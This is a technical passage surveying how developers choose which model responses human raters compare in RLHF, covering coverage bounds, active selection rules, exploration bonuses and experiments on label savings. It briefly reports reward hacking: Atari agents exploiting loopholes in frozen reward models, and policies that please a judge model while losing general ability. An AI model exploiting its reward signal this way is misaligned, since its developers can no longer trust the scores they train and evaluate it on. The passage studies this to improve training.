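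The trilemma mainly describes a shortage of raters. If ten million people from every country each compared a different pair of responses to one prompt, their comparisons would represent humanity far better than any existing dataset does, but they would have graded only about six in every trillion of the 3.4 × 10^18 effective responses. Conversely, a developer could cover the relevant features of responses thoroughly using raters who all share the same outlook. Proving the trilemma would therefore not prove that the action space is too large for human grading to cover, or vice versa.

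### Comparing the bounds with practice

The theorems usually require more data than developers have needed. Without its constants and logarithms, the formula from Zhan and colleagues gives about 9 million comparisons for 1,000 features, scores that differ by at most 2, a permitted error of 0.1 and perfect coverage (C = 1). In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models began to do better than chance after about 2,000 comparisons.

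The two numbers apply to different goals. Zhan and colleagues guarantee a nearly optimal policy for every reward function in the class, including the hardest to learn. A developer usually wants a policy better than the starting model, for preferences that pretraining has already made fairly easy to represent.

The bounds based on probability ratios are also uninformative at measured divergences. Song and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. The trained policy's divergence from the starting model was about 45 with DPO and about 27 with HyPO, their own method, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO. Even the lower figure implies a coverage coefficient of at least e^27, or 5 × 10^11. With a coefficient that large, C√ε guarantees a result within one point of the best only if the average squared error in the scores is below about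 4 × 10^−24.

The theory does better at predicting which method will win. HyPO needs no additional labels, but it samples responses from the policy, so its penalty can act on responses outside the dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO's win rate was 46.4%, compared with 42.2% for DPO. With a model twice the size, the figures were 50.5% and 44.4%. PPO, which samples from the policy and also uses a separate reward model, had a higher win rate than HyPO on the same task.

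## Which answers should people be asked to compare?

A developer can improve coverage without buying more labels by changing which responses raters see. The most direct change is on-policy sampling, in which raters compare responses from the current policy instead of responses from the starting model.

### Following the policy

On-policy sampling helps because training makes the responses that the reward model overrates more common, so raters see them more often. Suppose the starting model apologises needlessly once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model overrates these apologies. If the starting model supplies the pairs, only about one pair in 5,000 contains exactly one needless apology, so raters rarely get a chance to correct the reward model. Once training has raised the rate to 60% of responses, 48% of the pairs sampled from the policy contain exactly one, and raters can choose the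 response without it.

The developer has to correct a fault while some of the model's responses still lack it. If every response opens with an apology, both responses in every pair contain one. Comparisons only provide information about how responses differ, so no label would show whether people prefer responses with an apology. The developer would then have to include responses from an earlier model.

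In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of keeping the pairs up to date, using a large reward model in place of human raters. In the periodic schedule, they retrained the reward model and policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, using all the comparisons collected so far. In the online schedule, they adjusted the existing reward model and policy after every batch of 64 comparisons.

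Shortening the period keeps the pairs closer to the current policy but requires more training runs. The online schedule avoids retraining, but earlier online methods tended to collapse after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the signal that their policy update uses to raise or lower a response's probability. That signal is the response's predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half.

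Raters also need two responses that differ. For evaluation, Asghari and colleagues had the policy always pick its most likely token, which gives the same response every time. To collect comparisons, they had it pick at random among its five most likely tokens.

How freely a developer can choose pairs depends on who compares them. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu and colleagues distinguish paid annotation from feedback by the users of a live product. They measure a user's shortfall from a comparison as the reward of the best possible response minus the average reward of the two shown. If the best possible response is worth 3 points and the user sees responses worth 2 and 0, the shortfall is 2. A company that serves users has to keep that shortfall small, so it cannot show them a terrible response merely because the vote would be informative. A developer using paid raters can,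 because only the number of labels matters in that setting.

### Sixteen responses, 120 pairs, one label

Sampling a response from a model costs much less than having a person judge it. A developer can therefore sample many candidates for a prompt and ask a person to compare only two. Asghari and colleagues sample 16, which form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs, and send one pair for grading. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues sample 100, which form 4,950 pairs.

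The other candidates are still useful for training the policy. In the online schedule, the reward model scores all 16 candidates, and the policy update also uses the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones as a pair, although no person has compared them.

Passive exploration picks two different responses at random, without using the reward model. Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high reward-model scores. It gives each candidate a weight of e^(r/τ), where r is its score and τ is a temperature, and draws two candidates at random in proportion to the weights. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the chances of being drawn first are 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.25, the best candidate's chance rises to 98%. At very high temperatures, the method approaches passive exploration.

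Boltzmann exploration needs only an ordinary reward model, but a single score does not show how much evidence supports it. A response that scores 2 because raters have judged hundreds like it gets the same weight as one that scores 2 by accident.

### Disagreement between reward models

To find where evidence is thin, a developer can use an ensemble of reward models and ask raters to compare the pairs of answers on which the models' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues used this rule in 2017 to choose video clips for comparison. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) calls it a crude approximation of choosing the most informative comparison.

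The rule's main advantage is that it separates uncertainty that more labels could resolve from uncertainty that they could not. For example, two pairs might each have an average prediction of 50% that response A will win.

| | Every model predicts 0.5 | Half predict 0.1, half predict 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance between the models' predictions | 0 | 0.16 |
| Average of p(1 − p), the chance element in the vote | 0.25 | 0.09 |
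| Total variance of the vote | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The vote is equally unpredictable in both columns, but for different reasons. In the left column, every model predicts that raters are split, and one more vote would not change that prediction. In the right column, the models differ on which response people prefer, which is epistemic uncertainty that a vote reduces. If a rater picks A, the models that predicted 0.9 gave that choice nine times the probability that the others did. Reweighting the models by this ratio moves the average prediction from 0.5 to 0.82.

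Dwaracherla and colleagues call the resulting rule infomax:

1. Sample a set of responses to the prompt.
2. For every pair, have each reward model predict the chance that the first response wins.
3. Compute the variance of those predictions.
4. Send raters the pair with the highest variance.

Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a remark about water-rich foods is positive or negative in sentiment. Among 16 responses, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A vote between those two could show little more than a preference for short answers. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral". For a reading comprehension question about a 1933 order on gold, the two responses in the highest-variance pair gave the same reason for the order but supported it with different arguments.

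The selected pair changes as labels arrive. Once the models all predict that raters prefer one response to another, the variance for that pair falls and the rule selects a different pair.

### One network, many opinions

Training 100 separate reward models of nine billion parameters each would take a great deal of compute. An epistemic neural network produces a similar spread of reward estimates from one network. It has an extra input, an index z, and each value of z selects a different version of the reward function.

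In Asghari and colleagues' design, the large pretrained network processes each response once, and 100 small ensemble members then score it. Each member has one part whose random starting weights stay fixed and another that learns from the comparisons. The trained part learns to compensate for the random part on responses like the graded ones, so the members give those responses similar scores. It has had little training to do this for unfamiliar responses, so the scores there still differ. Together, the members add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

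Cercola and colleagues estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead of an ensemble. After training the model, they measure how sharply its loss rises when they change the weights in its final layer. The more sharply the loss rises, the more precisely the comparisons determine a weight, because fewer values would fit them well. This method, called the Laplace approximation, describes the plausible weights with a bell curve centered on the fitted ones. Applying it to a whole language model would require a table with a row and a column for every parameter, so they apply it only to the roughly 512 weights of the final layer.

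Both methods rely on one pretrained network, so they cannot detect that network's errors, just as an ensemble cannot detect errors that all its members share. If the network represents an accurate answer and a subtly false one in the same way, the predictions for that pair never vary, and the rule has no basis for sending the pair to a rater.

### Double Thompson sampling

Infomax can spend labels on responses that no sensible policy would give. In the following case, the reward models fall into two equal groups.

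| Response | Score from the first group | Score from the second group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0 | −4 |
| D | −2 | −2 |

One group of models predicts that A will beat B 73% of the time and the other predicts 27%, a variance of 0.05. For C against D, the groups predict that C will win 88% and 12% of the time, a variance of 0.15. Infomax therefore selects C and D for raters to compare, even though every model ranks both far below A and B.

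Double Thompson sampling looks for responses that might be the best. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Sample a set of responses, 100 in the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues.
2. Pick one version of the reward function at random and take its highest-scoring response.
3. Pick another version at random and take its highest-scoring response.
4. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 3. After a fixed number of failures, take the second response at random from the whole set.

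In the example, the first group ranks A highest and the second ranks B highest, so raters compare A with B. The method picks each response about as often as the reward functions rank it highest. If 60% of the functions ranked A highest, 30% B and 10% C, raters would compare A with B in 71% of comparisons, A with C in 22%, and B with C in 8%.

This rule suits a live product because it tends to show users two good responses. Liu and colleagues object that Dwaracherla and colleagues evaluated it in a setting where only the trained model's quality counts. There, a paid rater's time might be better spent on a poor response if the reward model could also learn something about good responses from the verdict.

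Cercola and colleagues combine the two aims. They choose one response by Thompson sampling, then score each possible second response by its strength and by the models' uncertainty about which of the two would win. A weight α sets the balance, from uncertainty alone at α = 0 to strength alone at α = 1.

### Fisher information

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) takes a different approach, borrowed from classical statistics, where researchers have long studied which experiments best determine the unknown numbers in a formula. The paper treats the features in a reward model's final layer as fixed and looks for the comparisons that would best determine their weights.

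The Fisher information measures how much a set of comparisons reveals about those weights. For pairs with feature differences z and predicted win probabilities p, it is

I = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

With one feature, z zᵀ is the squared difference. A pair's contribution then grows with that difference and with p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.0475 at p = 0.95. Shen and colleagues give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where the result is weak evidence of how good either player is.

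These two factors conflict. If two responses differ only in one feature with a weight of 1, their scores differ by the same amount as the feature does, so a large difference makes the winner nearly certain.

| Gap in score | Better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information, p(1 − p) × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

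The information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. With several features, a pair can avoid the trade-off between a large difference and an uncertain vote. If one response is much more accurate and the other much warmer, and raters value both qualities, their scores may be equal even though their features differ greatly. Such a pair gives more information than any in the table, because the vote is uncertain and raters must weigh one feature directly against the other.

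A batch of comparisons should also cover different features. Shen and colleagues therefore choose the batch that maximises the determinant of I, a rule called D-optimality. Two pairs that differ only in accuracy give a determinant of zero, however large the differences, because they provide no information about warmth. Replacing one of them with a pair that differs in warmth makes the determinant positive. The rule would also exclude a batch in which length and correctness always varied together.

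Real reward models have many more features. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Each comparison adds information along at most one new direction in the feature space, so even for the smaller model the determinant would stay at zero until raters had made at least 4,096 comparisons. Shen and colleagues describe the usual fix, which adds a small constant to every feature's information, as if the developer already knew a little about each weight. They also test a version that includes information from earlier comparisons, so that a new batch does not repeat them.

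There are about 10^242 ways to choose 100 pairs from 10,000, so checking every possible batch is infeasible. Shen and colleagues instead start with all the candidate pairs, estimate how much slightly reducing each pair's weight would lower the determinant, and keep the pairs with the largest effect.

Raters can also compare responses to different prompts, which the Bradley-Terry formula permits. Sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts form 7,680 pairs if both responses in a pair must answer the same prompt, and 523,776 if they can answer different ones. The larger set can include feature differences not found between responses to the same prompt, but raters then have to make judgments such as whether a good poem is better than a good tax explanation.

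### Choosing the prompts

Developers usually draw prompts at random from a large pool. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that this can fail no matter how the two responses to each prompt are chosen.

The example has N prompts with two possible responses each, A and B, described by two features. For all prompts but one, the responses differ only on the first feature, and A's features minus B's are (1, 0). For the remaining prompt, the difference is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights are α × (0.5, 0.87), which makes A better by α/2 points for every prompt.

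With far fewer labels than prompts, random sampling will probably miss the unusual prompt. If the raters also prefer A every time, the best fit puts all the weight on the first feature. The fitted reward model then ranks the responses correctly for every ordinary prompt but scores B higher by α/2 for the unusual one. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), so that raters almost always choose A. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 labels, this failure has a probability of at least 98%, and the policy loses 11.5 points on the ungraded prompt.

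Active Preference Optimization, their alternative, chooses the prompt and the responses together. For each pair with feature difference z, it computes the uncertainty

b = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where H is the Fisher information from all comparisons so far, plus a small constant for each feature. It finds the most uncertain pair for each prompt and then asks about the prompt whose pair is the most uncertain overall. If H is 25 for the first feature and 1 for the second, a pair that differs by one unit on the first has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one that differs by one unit on the second has an uncertainty of 1. In the example with the unusual prompt, labels on ordinary prompts reduce only the first feature's uncertainty, so the method soon turns to the prompt that random sampling would miss.

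Das and colleagues proved that the loss on the worst prompt then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons, so halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The failure described by the theorem affects rare prompts. In the example, random sampling gives the right answer to 99,999 prompts out of 100,000, and the average loss is only about 0.0001 points. Judging a method by its worst prompt makes sense if that prompt concerns, say, a medical emergency. But a pool of prompts from the web also contains garbled and pointless ones, which can have the most unusual features. A developer who always asks about the most uncertain prompt needs some way to exclude them.

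### A design for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that methods such as D-optimality and Active Preference Optimization reduce the wrong uncertainty. Zhao and Jun want to predict which response is preferred in every pair of a fixed pool, so once that is clear for a pair, exactly how strongly the response is preferred does not matter.

Suppose the labels so far place the score gap between 1 and 5 for one pair of responses, and between −0.2 and 0.6 for another. The first pair's winner is already known because the whole range is above zero, but either response in the second pair could still be better. A rule based only on width would have people compare the first pair, because its range is five times as wide.

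Zhao and Jun therefore divide each pair's uncertainty by the size of its gap. They spread the labels over the pool so as to minimise the largest value of

√(zᵀ I⁻¹ z) / |gap|

where I is the Fisher information from that spread of labels. Taking half the width of each range as the uncertainty and its midpoint as the gap, the ratio is 2/3 for the clear pair and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the doubtful one, so the doubtful pair takes priority. The labels need not all go to that pair, because comparisons of other pairs that differ on the same features also narrow its range.

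The true gaps are unknown, so Zhao and Jun use an adaptive method that estimates them as labels arrive. They also offer a simpler greedy rule that does not require solving an optimisation problem. Their guarantee depends on how hard the particular pool is, while earlier guarantees were for the worst case. The error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a gap of 0.1 takes about 100 times as many labels to resolve as a gap of 1.

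Das and colleagues judge a reward model by whether it finds the best response to each prompt. A reward model can pass that test even if it ranks a poor response above a middling one. Zhao and Jun count that ranking as an error, because policy training uses the whole scale of scores.

### Near-ties, moderate gaps or large margins

The rules for choosing pairs recommend very different gaps in the Fisher information table. Entropy sampling, an old rule in machine learning, picks pairs with a predicted probability closest to 0.5, so it would choose the gap of 0.1. Fisher information is highest at a gap of 2.4. The maximum-difference rule pairs the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores, so it would choose the gap of 5. Shen and colleagues report that Muldrew and colleagues combined the maximum-difference rule with entropy sampling in 2024.

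Some of the disagreement comes from different goals. Near-ties matter most for ordering every pair correctly, and moderate gaps matter most for estimating weights accurately. Large margins suit a developer who mainly wants to confirm which responses are good, so that the policy can learn to produce more of them.

Raters sometimes choose the response that the reward model ranks lower, and what their votes can reveal depends on why. Zhao and Jun assume that each pair of responses has one true gap in reward, which is never exactly zero, and that a known formula converts this gap into the probability that any rater picks the better response. Enough votes will then reveal the better response, but at a gap of 0.1, a majority vote on that pair alone would need about 1,100 independent raters to be right 95% of the time.

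More votes do not help in the same way when near-ties come from differences in taste. If half of all raters like brief replies and half like chatty ones, a thousand labels measure that split but do not make either reply better. Das and colleagues warn that too many noisy or ambiguous preferences can make the trained policy worse. Some of the disagreements among InstructGPT's raters may have come from differences in taste.

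The case for comparing responses with moderate gaps depends on the current reward model's estimate of p. If the model wrongly predicts that a response will win 95% of the time, the pair looks uninformative and may never reach a rater. Comparing pairs with large predicted gaps can expose such an error, because the model would need a large correction if a clear majority of raters disagreed with its confident prediction.

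When one response is much better than the other, votes are usually correct, but careless mistakes distort them more than they distort votes on close pairs. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. If a careful grader would be equally likely to pick either response, these random answers remove 19% of the information that a vote carries about the size of the gap. If a careful grader would pick the better response 95% of the time, they remove 55%, because they then account for about half of the votes for the worse response.

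Measuring disagreement between reward models avoids part of this dispute. It gives no priority to a pair that every model predicts will be a tie, and high priority to one that could be either a clear win or a clear loss. However, a new reward model has been trained on so few labels that even its uncertainty estimates depend mostly on its random starting weights.

### What the candidates leave out

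These rules choose from responses that a model has already produced. If the starting model gives an excellent response once in a million samples, a set of 16 candidates has a 0.0016% chance of containing one. Even if this rate held for all 200,000 training prompts in the study by Asghari and colleagues, sampling 16 responses per prompt would produce only about three excellent responses in total. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to several methods that improve the reward model but draw every candidate from a fixed language model.

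On-policy sampling helps only if training makes the excellent response more likely before anyone has graded it. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this may not happen. In their example there are two possible responses, and the starting model rarely gives the better one. The developer uses online DPO, a form of on-policy DPO that updates the policy after each comparison. With constant probability, every policy from the first

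½ × e^(1/(8β))

comparisons falls at least 1/8 of a point short of the best penalised reward. That is about 260 comparisons at β = 0.02, about 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005. A weak penalty would allow the policy to favour the better response almost exclusively, but the policy has no reason to do so until a rater has seen it.

### Exploration bonuses

The standard answer to this problem in reinforcement learning is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner acts as if the most favourable estimate of the rewards that fits the data were true. It earns a high reward if the estimate is right, and otherwise uses the lower reward it receives to correct the estimate.

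Optimistic scoring adds uncertainty to a response's score, whereas the pessimistic scoring that protects a policy from reward hacking subtracts it. Suppose a familiar response has a score of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has a score of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 1. Subtracting the uncertainty gives 0.9 and −0.5, so a pessimistic policy gives the familiar response. Adding it gives 1.1 and 1.5, so an optimistic policy tries the unfamiliar one. Optimistic scores can be used to choose what raters see during data collection, and pessimistic scores to choose what users see afterwards.

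Nobody can compute such a bonus separately for every response, so recent methods build it into training. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes their common form. Instead of choosing the reward function that best fits the comparisons, they choose the one that maximises

fit to the comparisons + α × the best penalised reward that any policy could reach

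The added term favours reward functions that give at least one response a very high score. Raising scores that the comparisons already determine would worsen the fit to the data, so the term mostly raises the scores of responses that the data barely constrain.

XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, achieves this without a separate reward model:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes one response and the starting model writes another.
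2. A rater compares the two.
3. The developer fits a new policy to all the comparisons so far by minimising the usual DPO loss plus α × the sum of log π(y), where the y are the starting model's responses.

Minimising XPO's extra term lowers the probability of the responses the starting model wrote. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses become more likely, including some that nobody has graded. In offline DPO, a similar drift towards ungraded responses is a fault, since no one checks the result. XPO causes this drift deliberately and then has raters judge the new policy's responses.

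The term is optimistic because DPO ties rewards to probabilities. For the exact solution, the best achievable value for a prompt equals r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for every response y. Lowering π(y) while r(y) stays the same therefore implies that a higher value is achievable. With β = 0.1, halving the probability of the starting model's response raises the implied value by 0.07.

Sampling one of the two responses from the starting model also matters. Xie and colleagues state that drawing both from the current policy can keep the method from exploring properly when β is small, even if the starting model covers good responses well.

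They proved that XPO comes within ε of the best penalised reward after a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to

C × log(number of candidate policies) / ε²

Here C compares the candidate policies with the best possible source of data, rather than with the starting model. In the two-response example, no policy can give either response more than twice as often as a source that gives each half the time. C is therefore at most 2, however rarely the starting model gives the better response, and the factor e^(1/(8β)) disappears.

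The guarantee holds only if the best policy is among the candidates and raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula. For an unrestricted set of policies, C can be as large as the number of possible responses, so the bound is useful only if the candidate policies resemble one another in some way. The number of comparisons also contains a factor of e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 55 for R = 1 and nearly 500 million for R = 5. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling* aims to remove this kind of exponential dependence on the largest reward.

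Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that existing bonuses are not optimistic. They show that, combined with a KL penalty, current versions steer exploration towards responses that the starting model already favours. This is plausible because, in the common form of the bonus, raising a response's score increases the best penalised reward in proportion to the probability that the best policy gives that response. A response with a probability of one in a million therefore gets a millionth of the push. They propose a bonus that depends on the starting model's probabilities and offsets this bias.

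### Why nobody searches every response

In principle, a developer could apply the selection rules to the whole action space instead of a list of candidates. Exact Thompson sampling would draw one plausible reward function and then find the response with the highest score under it, out of all possible responses. Liu and colleagues call this "intractable" for language models.

There are too many possible responses to score them all. By the earlier estimate, an exam question has about 10^21 effective responses of 200 tokens. Scoring a billion of them per second would take some 32,000 years, for one prompt and one draw of the reward function. Infomax would have to consider about 5 × 10^41 pairs. The search also cannot build the best response one token at a time, because the reward model scores only complete responses, and a promising opening may not lead to a good one.

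XPO replaces the search with ordinary gradient training, which changes the probabilities of all responses at once. But its guarantee assumes that each round finds the policy with the lowest possible loss. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, so training can settle in a local minimum with a higher loss. Xie and colleagues expect the loss to become harder to minimize as β approaches zero, which is also where on-policy sampling most needs a bonus.

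## How many human labels does careful selection save?

Researchers usually measure the benefit of a selection rule by how many labels it saves. If 2,000 selected pairs give the same quality as 10,000 random pairs, the gain is fivefold. Published results range from no gain to tenfold, with one projection of a thousandfold. Some of these figures combine the effect of selecting pairs with the effect of drawing them from the current policy, so they may overstate what selection contributes.

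### Atari games and simulated robots

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked people for 700 comparisons on each of several simulated robot tasks and 5,500 on each of seven Atari games. Raters needed three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1% of what the programs did. On the robot tasks, the programs did nearly as well as programs trained on the true reward, but the Atari results were more mixed.

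The team then tested the method with one part removed at a time. For these tests a computer supplied the labels, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. In the full method, the rater saw only the tenth of the candidate pairs on which the predictions of three reward models differed most. Random pairs sometimes worked better than selected ones. Collecting every comparison at the start gave poor results, including the endless rallies in Pong.

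A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped the selection rule. They found that it worked no better than choosing pairs at random and slowed updates to the reward model. Their programs learned nine games from up to 6,800 random comparisons per game, 500 of them before the main training and the rest during it.

They also tested what happens when the labels stop, by freezing the reward model from a successful run and training a new program on it from scratch. The new program did not do significantly better in any game than one trained with continuing labels, and it did much worse in three because it found loopholes in the reward model. When labelling continued during training, a rater could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common. The frozen reward models had already learned from the full set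 of labels, so more old labels would not necessarily have closed the loopholes.

Recordings of an expert playing the games saved more labels than selection did. They typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. In Q\*bert, a program trained on the recordings and 1,100 comparisons beat one trained on 6,800 comparisons alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. Both games are hard to explore, and a rater cannot reward good play that the program never shows.

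### Selection with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues isolated the effect of selection by keeping the language model fixed. Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, a selection rule picked two, and a simulated rater built on the larger Gemini Pro chose between them. Only the reward model learned from the choices. To test it, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the simulated rater compared the reward model's highest-scoring response to each prompt with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

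Double Thompson sampling, which looks for pairs of responses that might each be the best, needed about 3,000 comparisons to reach the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax, which picks the pair with the most disagreement, did very well early but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information that did not help find good responses.

Two features of the experiment may have enlarged the gain from careful selection. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,200 comparisons, so it never used all 30,000 random labels at once. One that kept older labels might have made better use of random pairs. Also, when shown the same pair twice, the simulated rater gave the same verdict only 62% of the time, whereas the raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

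Quality appeared to level off under every rule as labels accumulated. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the reward model, a small network on top of Gemini Nano's unchanged representations.

### Which rules save labels?

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods in 2025, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models labeled the pairs of responses in place of human raters. At each step, a method chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of 20,000, and the team then retrained their own reward model. They measured how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

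D-optimality, which looks for a batch of pairs that differ on many features, gave the best results and varied much less from run to run than the other methods. It worked even better with small batches and more frequent retraining. Allowing pairs of responses to different prompts helped most methods, especially entropy sampling, which picks near-ties. Shen and colleagues plot these differences but don't convert them into a number of labels saved.

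A theoretical example from Zhao and Jun shows why the saving depends on the pool. Suppose the pool has d pairs of responses, each differing on its own feature, so that a label on one pair gives no information about the others. The two responses differ in reward by 1 in every pair except one, where they differ by only ε. A rule based only on uncertainty spreads the labels over all the pairs and needs about d/ε² labels to find the better response in every pair. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule concentrates the labels on the near-tie and needs about d + 1/ε².

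With 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, careful selection needs 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. If every gap were 1, both rules would need about 100 labels, so careful selection would save nothing. Zhao and Jun also report consistent gains in reward-model accuracy and best-of-N results in experiments that included real preference datasets. They leave open how much these gains improve a language model trained with the reward model.

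### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a trial in which the language model also learned. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma that had been trained to imitate good answers but had not been through RLHF. They collected one comparison per prompt from a set of 200,000 training prompts on topics including writing, coding, mathematics and science. The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

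They compared four methods:

| Method | Who writes the responses | How the pair is chosen | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | At random | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Policy from the last round | At random | Every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | At random from 16 responses | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Most disagreement among 100 reward heads | Every 64 labels |

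To test a policy, the researchers had it answer 1,000 new prompts and used the simulated rater to compare its answers with the starting model's. The policy's win rate was the average probability that the rater would prefer its answer.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed policy matched the win rate of the offline policy trained on 200,000. Given enough labels, the periodic and online methods also did much better than the offline one. But at 20,000 labels, the periodic method would still have been in its first round, collecting comparisons between the starting model's responses as the offline method did.

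Asghari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a school mathematics problem, which is to find the distance walked by a person who would have covered 20 km more at 14 km/h instead of 10. The offline policy set up the right equations but made an algebra mistake and answered that none of the four options was correct. The information-directed policy worked out that the extra 4 km/h adds 20 km in five hours, so the person walked 50 km. Its answer improves on the offline policy's in correctness as well as style, but Asghari and colleagues chose this example because it was simple and extreme.

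### How much of the tenfold gain comes from selection?

Comparing the online and information-directed methods best isolates the effect of selection, because they differ mainly in how they choose the pair. Asghari and colleagues plot a separate curve for each method and conclude that online learning and guided exploration both bring very large gains. But the only multiple they state, more than ten, compares the information-directed method with the offline one, so it measures the combined gain.

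Part of the gain from online updating may come from more and better policy training per label, rather than from fresher comparisons. For each label, the offline method trains the policy on one pair of responses, while the online method trains it on four. Three of those four pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one and need no human label. The online method also includes the small positive constant that prevents collapse. The researchers tuned each of the four methods by trial and error, which makes it less likely that they handicapped the offline one. However, they say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

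The same simulated rater supplied the training labels and judged the final policies, so the experiment measures how quickly each method learns the simulator's preferences. If the simulator overrates a certain kind of answer, a policy that learns to give such answers will score well in the test. The simulator's choices also follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, whereas human choices follow it only roughly.

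A tenfold saving in labels can also correspond to a modest gain in quality. Suppose an offline policy has a win rate of 70%, and ten times as many labels would raise it to 76%. A method that reaches 76% with the original number of labels has a tenfold saving, but its win rate is only six points higher. The more slowly the offline policy improves with added labels, the larger the saving for the same improvement in win rate.

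### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. They fitted a curve to the results of each method and extended it:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve gives a 50% win rate, and b determines how quickly the remaining shortfall shrinks. If one method has a larger b than another, its advantage grows with each additional label.

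The stated gains, about tenfold at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold at a million, imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. The projected gain at a million labels is very sensitive to this ratio. If the gain at 20,000 labels stayed the same, the projected gain would be about seventyfold with a ratio of 1.5 and tenfold with a ratio of 1.

The experiment had prompts for 200,000 comparisons, so the formula extrapolates to five times that number for a million labels and 5,000 times for a billion. It also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, but all the curves in the 2024 trial appeared to level off.

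Even a billion comparisons would leave almost all of the answer space ungraded. A thousandfold gain, if it happened, would therefore have to come from choosing comparisons that do more to improve the reward model's scores for ungraded responses.

### A trial in which random pairs did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, April 2026) tested selection with online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes several responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better response in each selected pair, and the policy trains directly on those verdicts.

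The judges were again models. They ranged from an older reward model, DeBERTa, through the stronger Skywork-Reward-V2 and the safety-focused Beaver, to three sizes of GPT-5. The policies were four open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues trained them to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. They used 10,000 examples for each goal and ran most settings three times.

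Their active rule kept the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable. From the responses to those prompts, it selected the pairs with the largest difference in the reward that DPO infers from the policy's probabilities. The alternative picked pairs at random from the current policy's responses.

Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy to the starting model. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability, to catch policies that pleased the judge while getting worse at everything else. These are five of their 27 comparisons, with the change in accuracy in percentage points:

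| Goal and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
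| Instructions, Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

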